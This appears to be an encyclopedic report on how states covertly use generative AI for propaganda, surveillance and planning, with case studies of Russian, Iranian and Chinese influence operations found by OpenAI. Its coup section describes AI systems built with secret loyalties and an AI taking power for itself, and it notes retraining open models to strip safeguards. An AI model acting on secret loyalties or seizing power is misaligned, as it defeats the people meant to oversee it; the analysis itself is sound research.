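# Government use of frontier AI for propaganda and control, and whether states deploy it before the public knows

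## What does it mean for a government to use AI before the public knows?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Private companies build most of the leading systems and sell them to the public and to governments, and some governments also build their own. Governments use the technology to influence people in other countries, watch and censor people at home, sift through intelligence and plan for war, sometimes through wargames (simulated conflicts in which human or AI players make decisions and see the consequences). Much of this work begins in secret, and the public may learn of it months or years later, or never.

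How much a state can hide depends largely on which model it uses and on whose computers the model runs.

### Models, networks and propaganda

A model is the trained core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer's training process adjusts until the system performs well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019, was a frontier model then but would not be one now. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could write coherent text for about a page. Developers test new models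 before selling them, so the most capable models in existence are usually somewhat ahead of those the public can use, even when no government is involved.

Most people use a frontier model through its developer's service, which runs the model on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore inspect the traffic, block some of it and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the usual defences of such "closed" models as special training, classifiers that flag prohibited content, and enforcement of the rules of use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download them, run the model privately, beyond the developer's control, and alter it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have retrained numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks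 or to switch off the safeguards.

A user who wants this kind of privacy gives up some capability, but not much. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in computer attack and defence skills. A state can therefore use AI without a company monitoring its use and still have roughly the capability that the best closed models offered half a year ago.

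A classified network is a government computer system that is cut off from the public internet and open only to people with security clearance. An intelligence officer cannot paste secret files into an ordinary chatbot, because that would send them to a company's computers. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli firm AI21 Labs, said in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, "A security agency cannot work with a service like ChatGPT". The agency has to run a model on its own network. It can train one, download an open-weight one, or persuade a developer to install a closed one there. The last option gives the agency a frontier model, and depending on the contract, the developer may see much less of what the model is doing than it can with ordinary customers.

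*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines propaganda as a deliberate attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour in the interest of whoever makes it. This report uses "influence operation" to mean any organised attempt to change what a target audience believes or does. An operation is open if the sponsor signs it, as a state broadcaster does, and covert if the sponsor hides. The paper reserves the term for covert or deceptive efforts, but the wider sense also includes propaganda that governments publish under their own names. Neither sense requires the content to be false. The work of Russia's Internet Research Agency was covert because its staff posed online as Black Americans and as conservative American activists, and it would have been covert even if every post had been accurate. The audience can also be domestic.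 In 2021 Twitter removed a campaign supporting Tanzania's government that used false copyright complaints against Tanzanian activists.

A government can openly sponsor propaganda without disclosing that it used AI to make it. For example, a ministry can put its name on a video but not say that a model wrote the script.

### Four meanings of "earlier"

People who say that a state deploys AI "earlier than the public knows" may mean any of four situations, and the gap between the state and the public is far wider in some than in others.

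The most dramatic case is a hidden model, one that a government has built or obtained without the public knowing it exists. Unit 8200, the cyber unit of Israeli military intelligence, was training its own language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations well before +972 Magazine and its partners exposed the project in March 2025. That model was specialised for spoken Arabic and was not a frontier model. To show that a state secretly had a model better than any public one, one would want evidence that it had the means (chips, electricity, money, scarce engineers), or testimony or documents from inside the programme.

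A government has early access when it can use a developer's model before the public can. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, was using Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic had opened to only about 40 organisations. The model's existence was public, but the NSA had not been disclosed as a user. A list of customers with dates would show whether a government had this kind of access, and evidence about secret data centres would be irrelevant.

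Hidden use is undisclosed government use of a model whose existence is public. For example, an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call revealed that the Israeli army used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Most covert propaganda written with commercial chatbots is also hidden use. The state has no better tool than anyone else, and its only advantage is that its targets do not know it is using one. Purchase records, the developer's logs, or a stray chatbot phrase left in a published text can reveal such use.

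Hidden terms are undisclosed conditions, changes or relaxed restrictions under which a developer supplies a model to a government. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, American national security agencies were already using them, and the models refused fewer requests involving classified information than the company's ordinary ones. Claude Gov could also count as a briefly hidden model, since the public had not known that it existed. Outsiders can rarely discover hidden terms by testing, because they cannot compare the government version's answers with the public version's. They need the contract or a statement from someone who has read it.

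Each of these four claims needs its own evidence. If an agency gets a company's newest model some months early, that does not show that the agency owns a better one. A spy service that buys an ordinary chatbot subscription through a cloud reseller may have no special terms at all. People arguing about secret government AI often treat good evidence of hidden use as evidence of hidden models.

All four can be compared by their disclosure lag, the time between when a government starts using a system and when the public learns of it. The lag can be hard to measure. Anthropic's announcement did not say when the agencies had started using Claude Gov, so the start date is unknown. In the Israeli case, the end date is unclear. An intelligence officer described Unit 8200's project in a lecture at a Tel Aviv conference in 2024, but hardly anyone noticed until the press investigation the following year.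 Either date could count as when the public learned of it, but the later one seems more sensible if the purpose of public knowledge is to let people object.

### Where the worry came from

The modern version of the concern dates from GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model that was trained on eight million web pages only to predict the next word, but could continue almost any text a user gave it. OpenAI declined to publish the full model because it feared that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. The likely abuses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam.

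OpenAI then chose a staged release, publishing a family of models from the smallest upward and watching what happened after each step. It began in February 2019 with a version of 117 million parameters. In May it published one of 345 million and shared the two larger versions, including the full one, only with partners in the AI and security communities. The full model became public that November. For some months, then, these partners had a language model that the public did not, and OpenAI did this openly and deliberately. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, so it hoped only to limit the number of early users and gain some time for discussion. It also urged governments to monitor the spread of such systems more systematically.

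The main worry was soon about states. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, such as rewriting a news article to fit a chosen worldview. GPT-3 did some of them well with little help and did better with a skilled human editor. The researchers concluded that a system of this kind was "well within the capacity of foreign governments", and they named China and Russia. They considered their results a low estimate of what a government could do, since it would have more money and fewer scruples.

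Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists of every kind, including firms that run campaigns for hire as well as states. Private individuals carried out the early demonstrations they cite. In October 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. Another researcher later posted more than 30,000 machine-written messages on the message board 4chan.

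The forecast was half right. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) described five campaigns that used the tools, run by operators in Russia, China and Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. But AI had not meaningfully enlarged the audience of any of them, and in August 2026 OpenAI still found relatively small audiences for a campaign of Russian origin.

### Grades of evidence

Knowledge of secret programmes comes from sources of very unequal quality, and five grades cover nearly all of it.

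Official documents, such as laws, budgets, contracts, court filings and officials' on-the-record statements, are good evidence only of what a government admits. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) point out in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* that such disclosures can be late and selective, and that they capture formal adoption better than daily practice. American federal agencies must publish inventories of their uses of AI, but the rule exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security uses in general. A system's absence from the inventories is therefore not evidence that the NSA or the army lacks it.

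A developer's report may be a product announcement or a threat report, which is an AI developer's or platform's published account of misuse that it found and stopped on its own service. The company has logs that no outsider can see, so its account of what users did is hard to improve on. But it sees only its own service and chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's models, so each developer would have seen only part of the operation. Threat reports also give stronger evidence of what an account did than of who gave the orders, since an operator working from Russia may not be paid by the Russian state.

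A leak is an internal document or recording released without its owner's permission, such as the NSA files Edward Snowden gave to journalists in 2013. An authentic leak can be the best evidence of intentions, because it was not meant for the public. It is also incomplete, because someone chose what to take. Forgery is a real possibility until an independent party has checked the leaked material.

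Press reports that cite unnamed officials need more care than they usually get. Their reliability depends on how many sources there were and whether those people were in a position to know. Axios had two sources for the NSA's use of Mythos, but only one for the claim that use was spreading within the Defense Department. Reuters repeated the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) and said it could not immediately verify it, so the two reports rest on the same sources.

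The last grade is inference from indirect traces. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that lithium was the fuel of the new hydrogen bomb. Atkinson and O'Bryan take this as their model. They ran a detector of machine-written text over some 3,000 public documents from American and Chinese government-related sources, and found statistically significant signs of AI writing in four of the ten sources by 2026. Researchers can make such inferences without anyone's permission, but an inference is weaker if other explanations remain plausible. Detectors also make mistakes, and a press officer's use of a chatbot reveals little about military use.

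A single article often mixes grades of evidence. Anthropic stated that Claude Gov was in use in classified environments, but the claim that the models could run at the top secret level came from an unnamed person in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). A named officer had spoken publicly about the Israeli model, so its existence is well supported, but the journalists could not establish whether the army had started using it.

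A use of AI is "documented" if the evidence comes from official papers, developers' reports or authenticated leaks, and "reported" if it comes from unnamed sources. An inference is only as strong as the traces that support it, and without any traces it is conjecture. The common argument that a state must have a capability because it would want one and could afford it is therefore conjecture. The same standard should apply to the United States, China and Israel, although their records will not be equally full. A country with an inquisitive press and companies that publish leaves more evidence, so a longer list of American or Israeli cases is not in itself a sign that those governments do more in secret.

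## Why would a government adopt AI quietly?

A government's motives indicate which uses of AI it would try to hide and which it would prefer to advertise. Scholars of military secrecy have long studied the same choice for submarines, aircraft and electronic weapons, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

### Weapons that stop working once the enemy knows

Some military capabilities may not work at all if an adversary learns of them, whereas most weapons, such as tanks, still do. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call these clandestine capabilities. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of submarine tracking. In the 1960s the United States could follow Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret because it feared the Soviets would make them quieter. The Soviets did so after a spy ring revealed the secret, and the United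 States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability.

Secrecy has a political drawback, because a weapon cannot deter a rival who doesn't know it exists. If the owner announces it without proof, the rival may suspect a bluff, but a convincing demonstration may also show the rival which weaknesses to fix. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) argues that in a long peacetime rivalry, the political gain from revealing a capability is sometimes worth the military loss. The choice depends on whether the owner has another way to do the same job and how well the rival could respond with a countermeasure. A state should conceal a capability that it cannot replace and the rival can easily counter, but it can reveal one that is replaceable and that the rival will be slow to counter.

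Two cases from the 1980s fit this pattern. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have easily fixed the weaknesses it exploited, and the US government never hinted at the programme. By contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that the Soviet government was lying about the incident. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were a powerful, slow-moving bureaucracy that would probably resist changing its procedures.

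An ordinary language model resembles the tank. A rival who learns that an army uses a chatbot to summarise intelligence reports cannot switch it off. The rival can get a similar tool, but could do that anyway by downloading an open-weight model. Publicity can ruin a particular operation by exposing the software flaw a model found, the fake accounts it writes for, or the pattern it uses to identify a submarine. The theory therefore predicts secrecy about uses and targets more strongly than secrecy about models. The main exception would be a model far ahead of anything public, because rivals who heard of it would learn that such a model could be built. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated this kind of danger from technological diffusion for clandestine capabilities in general.

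### Propaganda, politics at home and habit

Governments keep covert propaganda secret for a simpler reason. The Russian employees who posed as American activists needed readers to take them for Americans. Readers who learn that a foreign government pays for the posts have a reason to discount them, and platforms have a reason to delete the accounts. But the state only has to hide its sponsorship. It could admit to owning a language model and still run the operation, though more people might then look for the output.

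At home, a government may want to avoid a court case or angry voters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used for surveillance, policing, fraud detection or military targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It finds that systems run by executive authorities, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight, and that the features that enable authoritarian practices appear in democracies too. The sample includes only systems with enough public documentation to study, so it cannot show how much remains secret.

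Domestic control also gives rulers a reason to be open. Sania and colleagues describe "anticipatory repression", in which surveillance and intimidation discourage opposition before it starts. People censor themselves only if they believe somebody may be watching. A ruler who wants this effect should publicise the cameras and perhaps exaggerate what the software can do, while hiding whom it has singled out.

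An agency can buy AI secretly without deciding to hide it, even if nobody would have objected, because some government purchasing is already secret. American agencies must normally open their contracts to competition, except where disclosing their needs would compromise national security. Intelligence agencies and parts of the military also have unvouchered funds, which they can spend on research without explaining what it is for. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) quotes a senior official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, as saying in 2001 that the office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s.

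Joseph and Poznansky also explain why officials might hide research from their own superiors. In their model, a researcher has a risky idea that needs a pilot test before a manager can decide whether to develop it. In an open agency, the manager has to approve the pilot and would share the blame for a scandal, so she refuses even if the idea is good. In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the pilot without her knowledge, though this is harder for him, and tell her only if it works. The manager does better not to look, even when looking takes no effort, because she would find something unsavoury and have to stop it. This can happen even if the two want the same thing.

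Their examples are CORONA, the programme that produced the American reconnaissance satellite, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt at mind control. Two Cold War cases cannot show how common the pattern is. AI does seem to fit it, since an analyst with a downloaded model can try a doubtful idea in an afternoon, without the budget a satellite requires. The head of the agency might know no more about the attempt than the public does.

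Suppliers may also want secrecy, to protect prices and technical details or to keep staff and other customers from learning which restrictions they have relaxed for a government. But confidentiality probably hides the terms of a deal more reliably than its existence, because suppliers also have reasons to publicise their work. According to an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, defence start-ups must attract investors long before they earn much from the Defense Department, so they publish videos, tests and product plans from which China can learn. Anthropic announced that American agencies were using Claude Gov.

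### Reasons to announce

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described the department's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen argues that a state may gain by revealing a secret capability during a crisis if doing so can substitute for direct military action, reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or compensate for weakness on the battlefield. Revealing a capability can also make a rival waste money. Another article in War on the Rocks lists the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the cases in which the United States successfully used disclosure against the Soviet Union.

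Prestige matters because voters, allies and undecided governments are watching too. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's study, notes that people tend to side with likely winners. He recalls that Soviet warships looked invincible with their missiles and antennae on deck, though duller-looking American ships carried better missiles out of sight in the hull. AI is even harder to display, since a data centre looks like a warehouse, so a government that wants credit for its AI has to publish something.

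A government also has to explain its plans to people whose help it needs. Legislators want to know what they are paying for, engineers who could work for a private laboratory want to know what they would be building, and allies who plan joint operations need to know how far they can trust a machine's contribution. These pressures are weaker than they look, because a government can satisfy all three groups in private briefings. The public learns nothing from these briefings, though each one increases the number of people who could leak the secret.

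Another reason for a state with a commanding lead to speak openly is that a frightened rival may attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the problem as a game. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI, and it knows whether it would use that advantage to override state B's sovereignty. B knows only the probability π that A is restrained. A can send a signal, and B then chooses whether to start a preventive conflict. In a simplified version, suppose that B would lose L to an aggressive A and c in a preventive conflict. Without a signal, B attacks if (1 − π) × L is greater than c. A restrained A would therefore like to send a signal that an aggressive state would lose too much by imitating.

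Secrecy can also speed up a race. A comment on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a state without good information about its rival has to assume the rival is at least as far along, and will then do as little as it can on safety. Rivals cannot easily reassure each other, however. *Dual Use Deception* argues that states struggle to monitor a technology whose military and civilian versions look alike, and that if the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, proving compliance can expose other secrets. AI appears to have both problems.

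Governments can often avoid choosing between disclosure and secrecy by revealing what a weapon does and hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that stealth aircraft worked while allegedly feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. A ministry can do the same by announcing that it "uses AI" while keeping the model, the data and the targets secret.

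Hiding a tool completely also makes it less useful. Holmes warns that forces that never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions will use it badly. Green and Long describe classified wargames in which most players lack clearance for the most secret programmes and have to trust that these capabilities, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", will work.

### A worked example

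The following numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and only illustrate how the incentives combine. Let g be the monthly gain from having a tool that others do not know about, T the expected number of months until exposure, A the gain from announcing the tool, and C the expected cost of being caught. The state hides the tool if

g × T > A + C.

Suppose a covert propaganda tool brings a state 5 units of benefit a month and should last 18 months before someone exposes it, so hiding it is worth 90. Announcing it would bring 5 units of prestige. If investigators exposed the tool and tied it to the state, the state would lose 40. They have a three in four chance of making that link, so the expected loss, C, is 30. The state hides the tool because 90 is greater than 35, the sum of the prestige it gives up and the expected loss.

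If the state instead has a weapon meant to deter an attack, it announces the weapon. Surprise is valuable only if war breaks out, so secrecy gains the state just 1 unit a month, or 36 over three years, and being caught with the weapon would lose it 5. Announcing the weapon gains 80, because rivals who know of it may not attack.

| Tool | g × T | A + C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert propaganda tool | 5 × 18 = 90 | 5 + 30 = 35 | Hide |
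| Deterrent weapon | 1 × 36 = 36 | 80 + 5 = 85 | Announce |
| Deterrent weapon that a rival can cheaply counter | 1 × 36 = 36 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Hide |

The last row accounts for Green and Long's point about countermeasures. If the rival can disable the weapon soon after hearing of it, the announcement deters only briefly, and the value of announcing falls from 80 to 10. CANOPY WING would belong in this row.

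The propaganda tool is worth hiding if the state expects it to stay secret for more than seven months. A government that fears no penalty, because it controls its press and courts and does not care what foreigners think, would hide it if it expected more than one month of secrecy. If the tool's value comes from having a better model than anyone else, and rivals would catch up after six months, secrecy would be worth only 30 and the state would do better to announce the tool.

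The formula treats the state as one careful decision-maker, which it rarely is. An agency may collect the whole monthly gain while a minister takes the blame if the secret gets out. The agency will then hide tools that the government as a whole would do better to disclose.

### Rule without soldiers and officials

Permanent control of a country would be worth far more than any gain in that table. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the strongest case that AI could provide such control in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey him, officials to administer his orders and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group could seize power and govern without their cooperation.

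The argument involves three possibilities, which may occur separately or together. A few people might have exclusive access to AI that surpasses humans at strategy, persuasion and weapons development. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Or somebody might build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state, so that the systems side with that person at the critical moment.

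Only secret loyalties depend on concealment, and the plotter has to hide them from the government's own inspectors as well as from the public. A president could introduce obedient AI systems openly and justify them as a way to improve efficiency. Exclusive access might last longer if nobody knew about it, but a publicly known monopoly would also work if it were well guarded.

Estimates of the danger are judgements. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Davidson, puts it at about 10% over the next 30 years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe AI risks. They gave it more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical countermeasures. But that category covers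 much more than coups, and Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a model like Anthropic's restricted Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a state at a decisive moment. If armies came to rely on autonomous weapons, a small group might disable some of them and take over others. The post treats access as the more immediate problem, because Anthropic, a private company, was deciding who could use Mythos and who could prepare against it.

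A secret AI tool may help plotters prepare a coup, but they still have to be seen winning. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research that explains coups as coordination problems, in which military units are more likely to comply if they see signs that the plotters are in control and expect others to support them. Davidson and his co-authors could answer that machines don't need this persuasion, but that is true only after machines have replaced most of the soldiers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers gradual consolidation probably more plausible than a coup. Officials would keep signing decisions while the AI infrastructure determined which options they had, and this could happen without a plot.

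As AI capabilities spread, a monopoly on them becomes harder to keep, but more potential plotters can get them. The forum post on Mythos predicts that similar abilities will reach competing companies and eventually open models. The danger then depends on whether defenders can repair their systems before attackers gain those abilities.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so a system with aims of its own could take power instead. A would-be ruler who understood this would find a coup less attractive, although people who attempt coups are often willing to take big risks.

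Institutions may also be slow to adopt AI. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he expected the shift away from human thinking in combat to take decades. He expected the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, where software needs no fuel or transport. Institutional slowness is more likely to delay the replacement of whole armies than a small unit's secret use of a chatbot.

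### The information-warfare argument

LessWrong has also hosted a broader argument that states must already be using AI to manipulate people in secret. The pseudonymous contributor trevor (2023) supplied part of it in *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits*, which stressed the role of people who carry a message to others. The fuller argument starts from the fact that armies have always studied morale, recruitment and the enemy's mind. On this view, nuclear weapons and public aversion to casualties have since made open war less attractive and influence more attractive, and the most valuable targets are elites such as scientists, who are best reached through other people.

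Social media companies record how billions of people react to what they see, and can keep trying combinations of posts until something works. Intelligence agencies would want this ability and can recruit from the companies that have it. Users would leave if they knew they were experimental subjects, so the research would have to be covert. On this argument, it is reasonable to assume by default that secret, large-scale research into manipulation is happening.

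Its premise about military interest is sound, but armies have been fairly open about that interest. In October 2018, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Association of the United States Army published *The Influence Machine* (Telley, 2018), in which an American major presented automated information operations as a means of defeating an adversary strategically. According to an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, many of the largest militaries want to exploit AI. The article also discusses possible uses of AI in information operations.

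The later steps are much weaker. A record of what makes people stop scrolling shows what holds their attention, but not that anyone can use it to change their political beliefs. An agency's ability to hire engineers does not show that it has hired them for this purpose. The argument also relies on the programme's need for secrecy to explain the lack of evidence, so the world would look much the same whether or not the programme existed.

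People also infer too much from more specific reports. The blog post *The U.S. hopes to carry out AI-generated propaganda campaigns* discusses US Special Operations Command's interest in automated propaganda, then calls it "very likely" that other states already use such systems, but cites no contract, account or document from any of those states.

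## How have governments used generative AI for propaganda abroad?

Most of what the public knows about AI in covert influence operations comes from developers' threat reports. In May 2024, OpenAI described operations that had used its models for short comments, longer articles, names and biographies for fake accounts, background research, translations and simple code. According to KQED, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said that all of these operations mixed AI-written material with human work. He said AI had increased their output and improved their translations but had not solved their main problem, which was getting the material in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

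Some operators have since become better at distributing their content, mostly by using old methods. The clearest examples are a Russian and an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026.

### A false research centre

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI describes a group of ChatGPT users, apparently in Russia, that it named "Dark Clark". OpenAI does not offer its service there, so the group connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the group mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of its work seemed meant to affect politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The group answered to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify, so nobody outside the operation knows who chose the targets or whether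 AI had any part in the planning.

The operators first invented a false identity, Mia Clark, and used it to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Posing as Clark, they hired, paid and directed researchers, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre. Much of the material seemed to be original research by these employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The work would have given the operators a respectable name and local staff, even though honest articles about India do nothing to harm Ukraine.

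The operators used ChatGPT for part of their content work, translating and editing material and writing fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these fakes circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Most of the operators' ChatGPT use, however, did not involve making fakes.

The operators carried out their most successful placement themselves. In May 2026, by their own account, they emailed schools in Lima from an address that purported to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War era. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators claimed that some schools complied and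 sent back photographs.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event had taken place at a school. A Polish news report on it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. A language model may have polished the Spanish in the emails, but the trick required only a plausible address, some knowledge of Polish history and a head teacher who followed the instructions.

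The operators used ChatGPT mostly for the last step, writing reports to their superior. They exaggerated in some of these reports, for example by claiming credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had already linked that story to another Russian network. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had wanted to do less work, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

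OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads into public discussion. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. According to NPR, the company judged the reach by a political figure's response, so the rating depends heavily on one person's reaction to one story and doesn't measure how many people believed it. The evidence that the operators caused the school event comes partly from their own reports, which OpenAI warned against taking at face value. Press stories match the reports and make it more likely that the operators caused the event, but they had taken credit for other people's work before.

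The evidence linking Dark Clark to the Russian state is weaker than the evidence linking it to Russia. OpenAI found signs that it was connected to Politology, also known as La Compania, a network that grew out of the operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose Internet Research Agency tried to influence the 2016 American election. According to Lautman, leaked documents published in February 2026 by the journalists' group Forbidden Stories and its partners indicate that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had taken over Politology. In July, another group of investigators found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions for its work in the Central African Republic, but they did not establish that Dark Clark used those accounts.

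The Dark Clark operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and took credit for its work. OpenAI could not tell whether they belonged to Politology or were exaggerating again.

### Invented journalists

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", relied on seven fake journalists rather than an institution. Its operators prompted ChatGPT mainly in Persian and used it to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. ChatGPT also drafted the fake journalists' emails pitching the articles to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names in roughly a dozen outlets, mostly small and midsize ones that covered international affairs. The earliest dated from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. If the operators used AI for the first article, about 15 months passed before the operation was disclosed.

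The count of articles overstates how many editors they fooled. One fake author posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. The British-based Middle East Monitor is a better example of success. It ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR, and has since removed their author pages. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, though this does not show how many people read the planted articles.

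The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. The operators and the AI tool were the same in both cases, but the channel was different. The result fits OpenAI's conclusion from the 30 covert operations it had exposed over two and a half years, that operations which got material into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those which relied on fake accounts.

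| Step | Dark Clark | Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | People ran a research centre behind one invented woman | People posed as seven invented journalists |
| Content | Hired researchers wrote most of the centre's articles; AI wrote some forged documents and audio scripts | AI polished long articles and wrote batches of comments |
| Placement | People deceived schools and got stories into the press | AI drafted the pitches; editors accepted some of the articles |
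| Reports to superiors | AI wrote most of them, with exaggerations | AI drafted them |

Linvill thought AI mattered more to the Iranians than to the Russians. He said that a few years earlier, an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But OpenAI could not identify the operators or who paid them. Their activity looked like the work of a firm that runs campaigns for hire, so the Iranian government's involvement is an inference from the subject and the location.

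### Chinese comments on American data centres

The two Chinese operations described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) used fake accounts and achieved very little. OpenAI named the first "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. They started with a genuine news story, such as a regional paper's report on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator buys promises of future electricity supply. They then asked ChatGPT for short comments or comic strips that blamed data centres and AI for rising household bills. Accounts posing as ordinary Americans posted these on X with links to real articles.

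The operators uploaded a work report to ChatGPT that described a method for using Facebook: create believable characters who post about daily life and current affairs, have them interact so that their support for one another looks natural, buy advertising, and keep backup accounts in case Facebook closes the first ones. They also asked for code to automate logging in and managing interactions on several platforms. OpenAI considered one of their tactics new. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and wrote to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, encouraging him to talk about American policy failures to the real audience that already followed him.

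OpenAI called the second operation "Tech and Tariffs". Its operators asked for cartoons and comments accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also asked for material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The users' vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

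Both operations drew almost no response. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest category, which means it stayed on a single platform and showed no sign of spreading beyond the operation's own accounts. The Chinese embassy in Washington told reporters it was not familiar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*.

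OpenAI also had an interest in the subject, because it depends on new data centres and accounts in the same X network had falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* presented the report as useful to politicians who wanted to dismiss opposition to data centres as a Chinese plot. The report's evidence does not support that claim. It shows that Chinese operators joined an American debate, which OpenAI itself called legitimate, and OpenAI found no sign that the operators had shifted public opinion.

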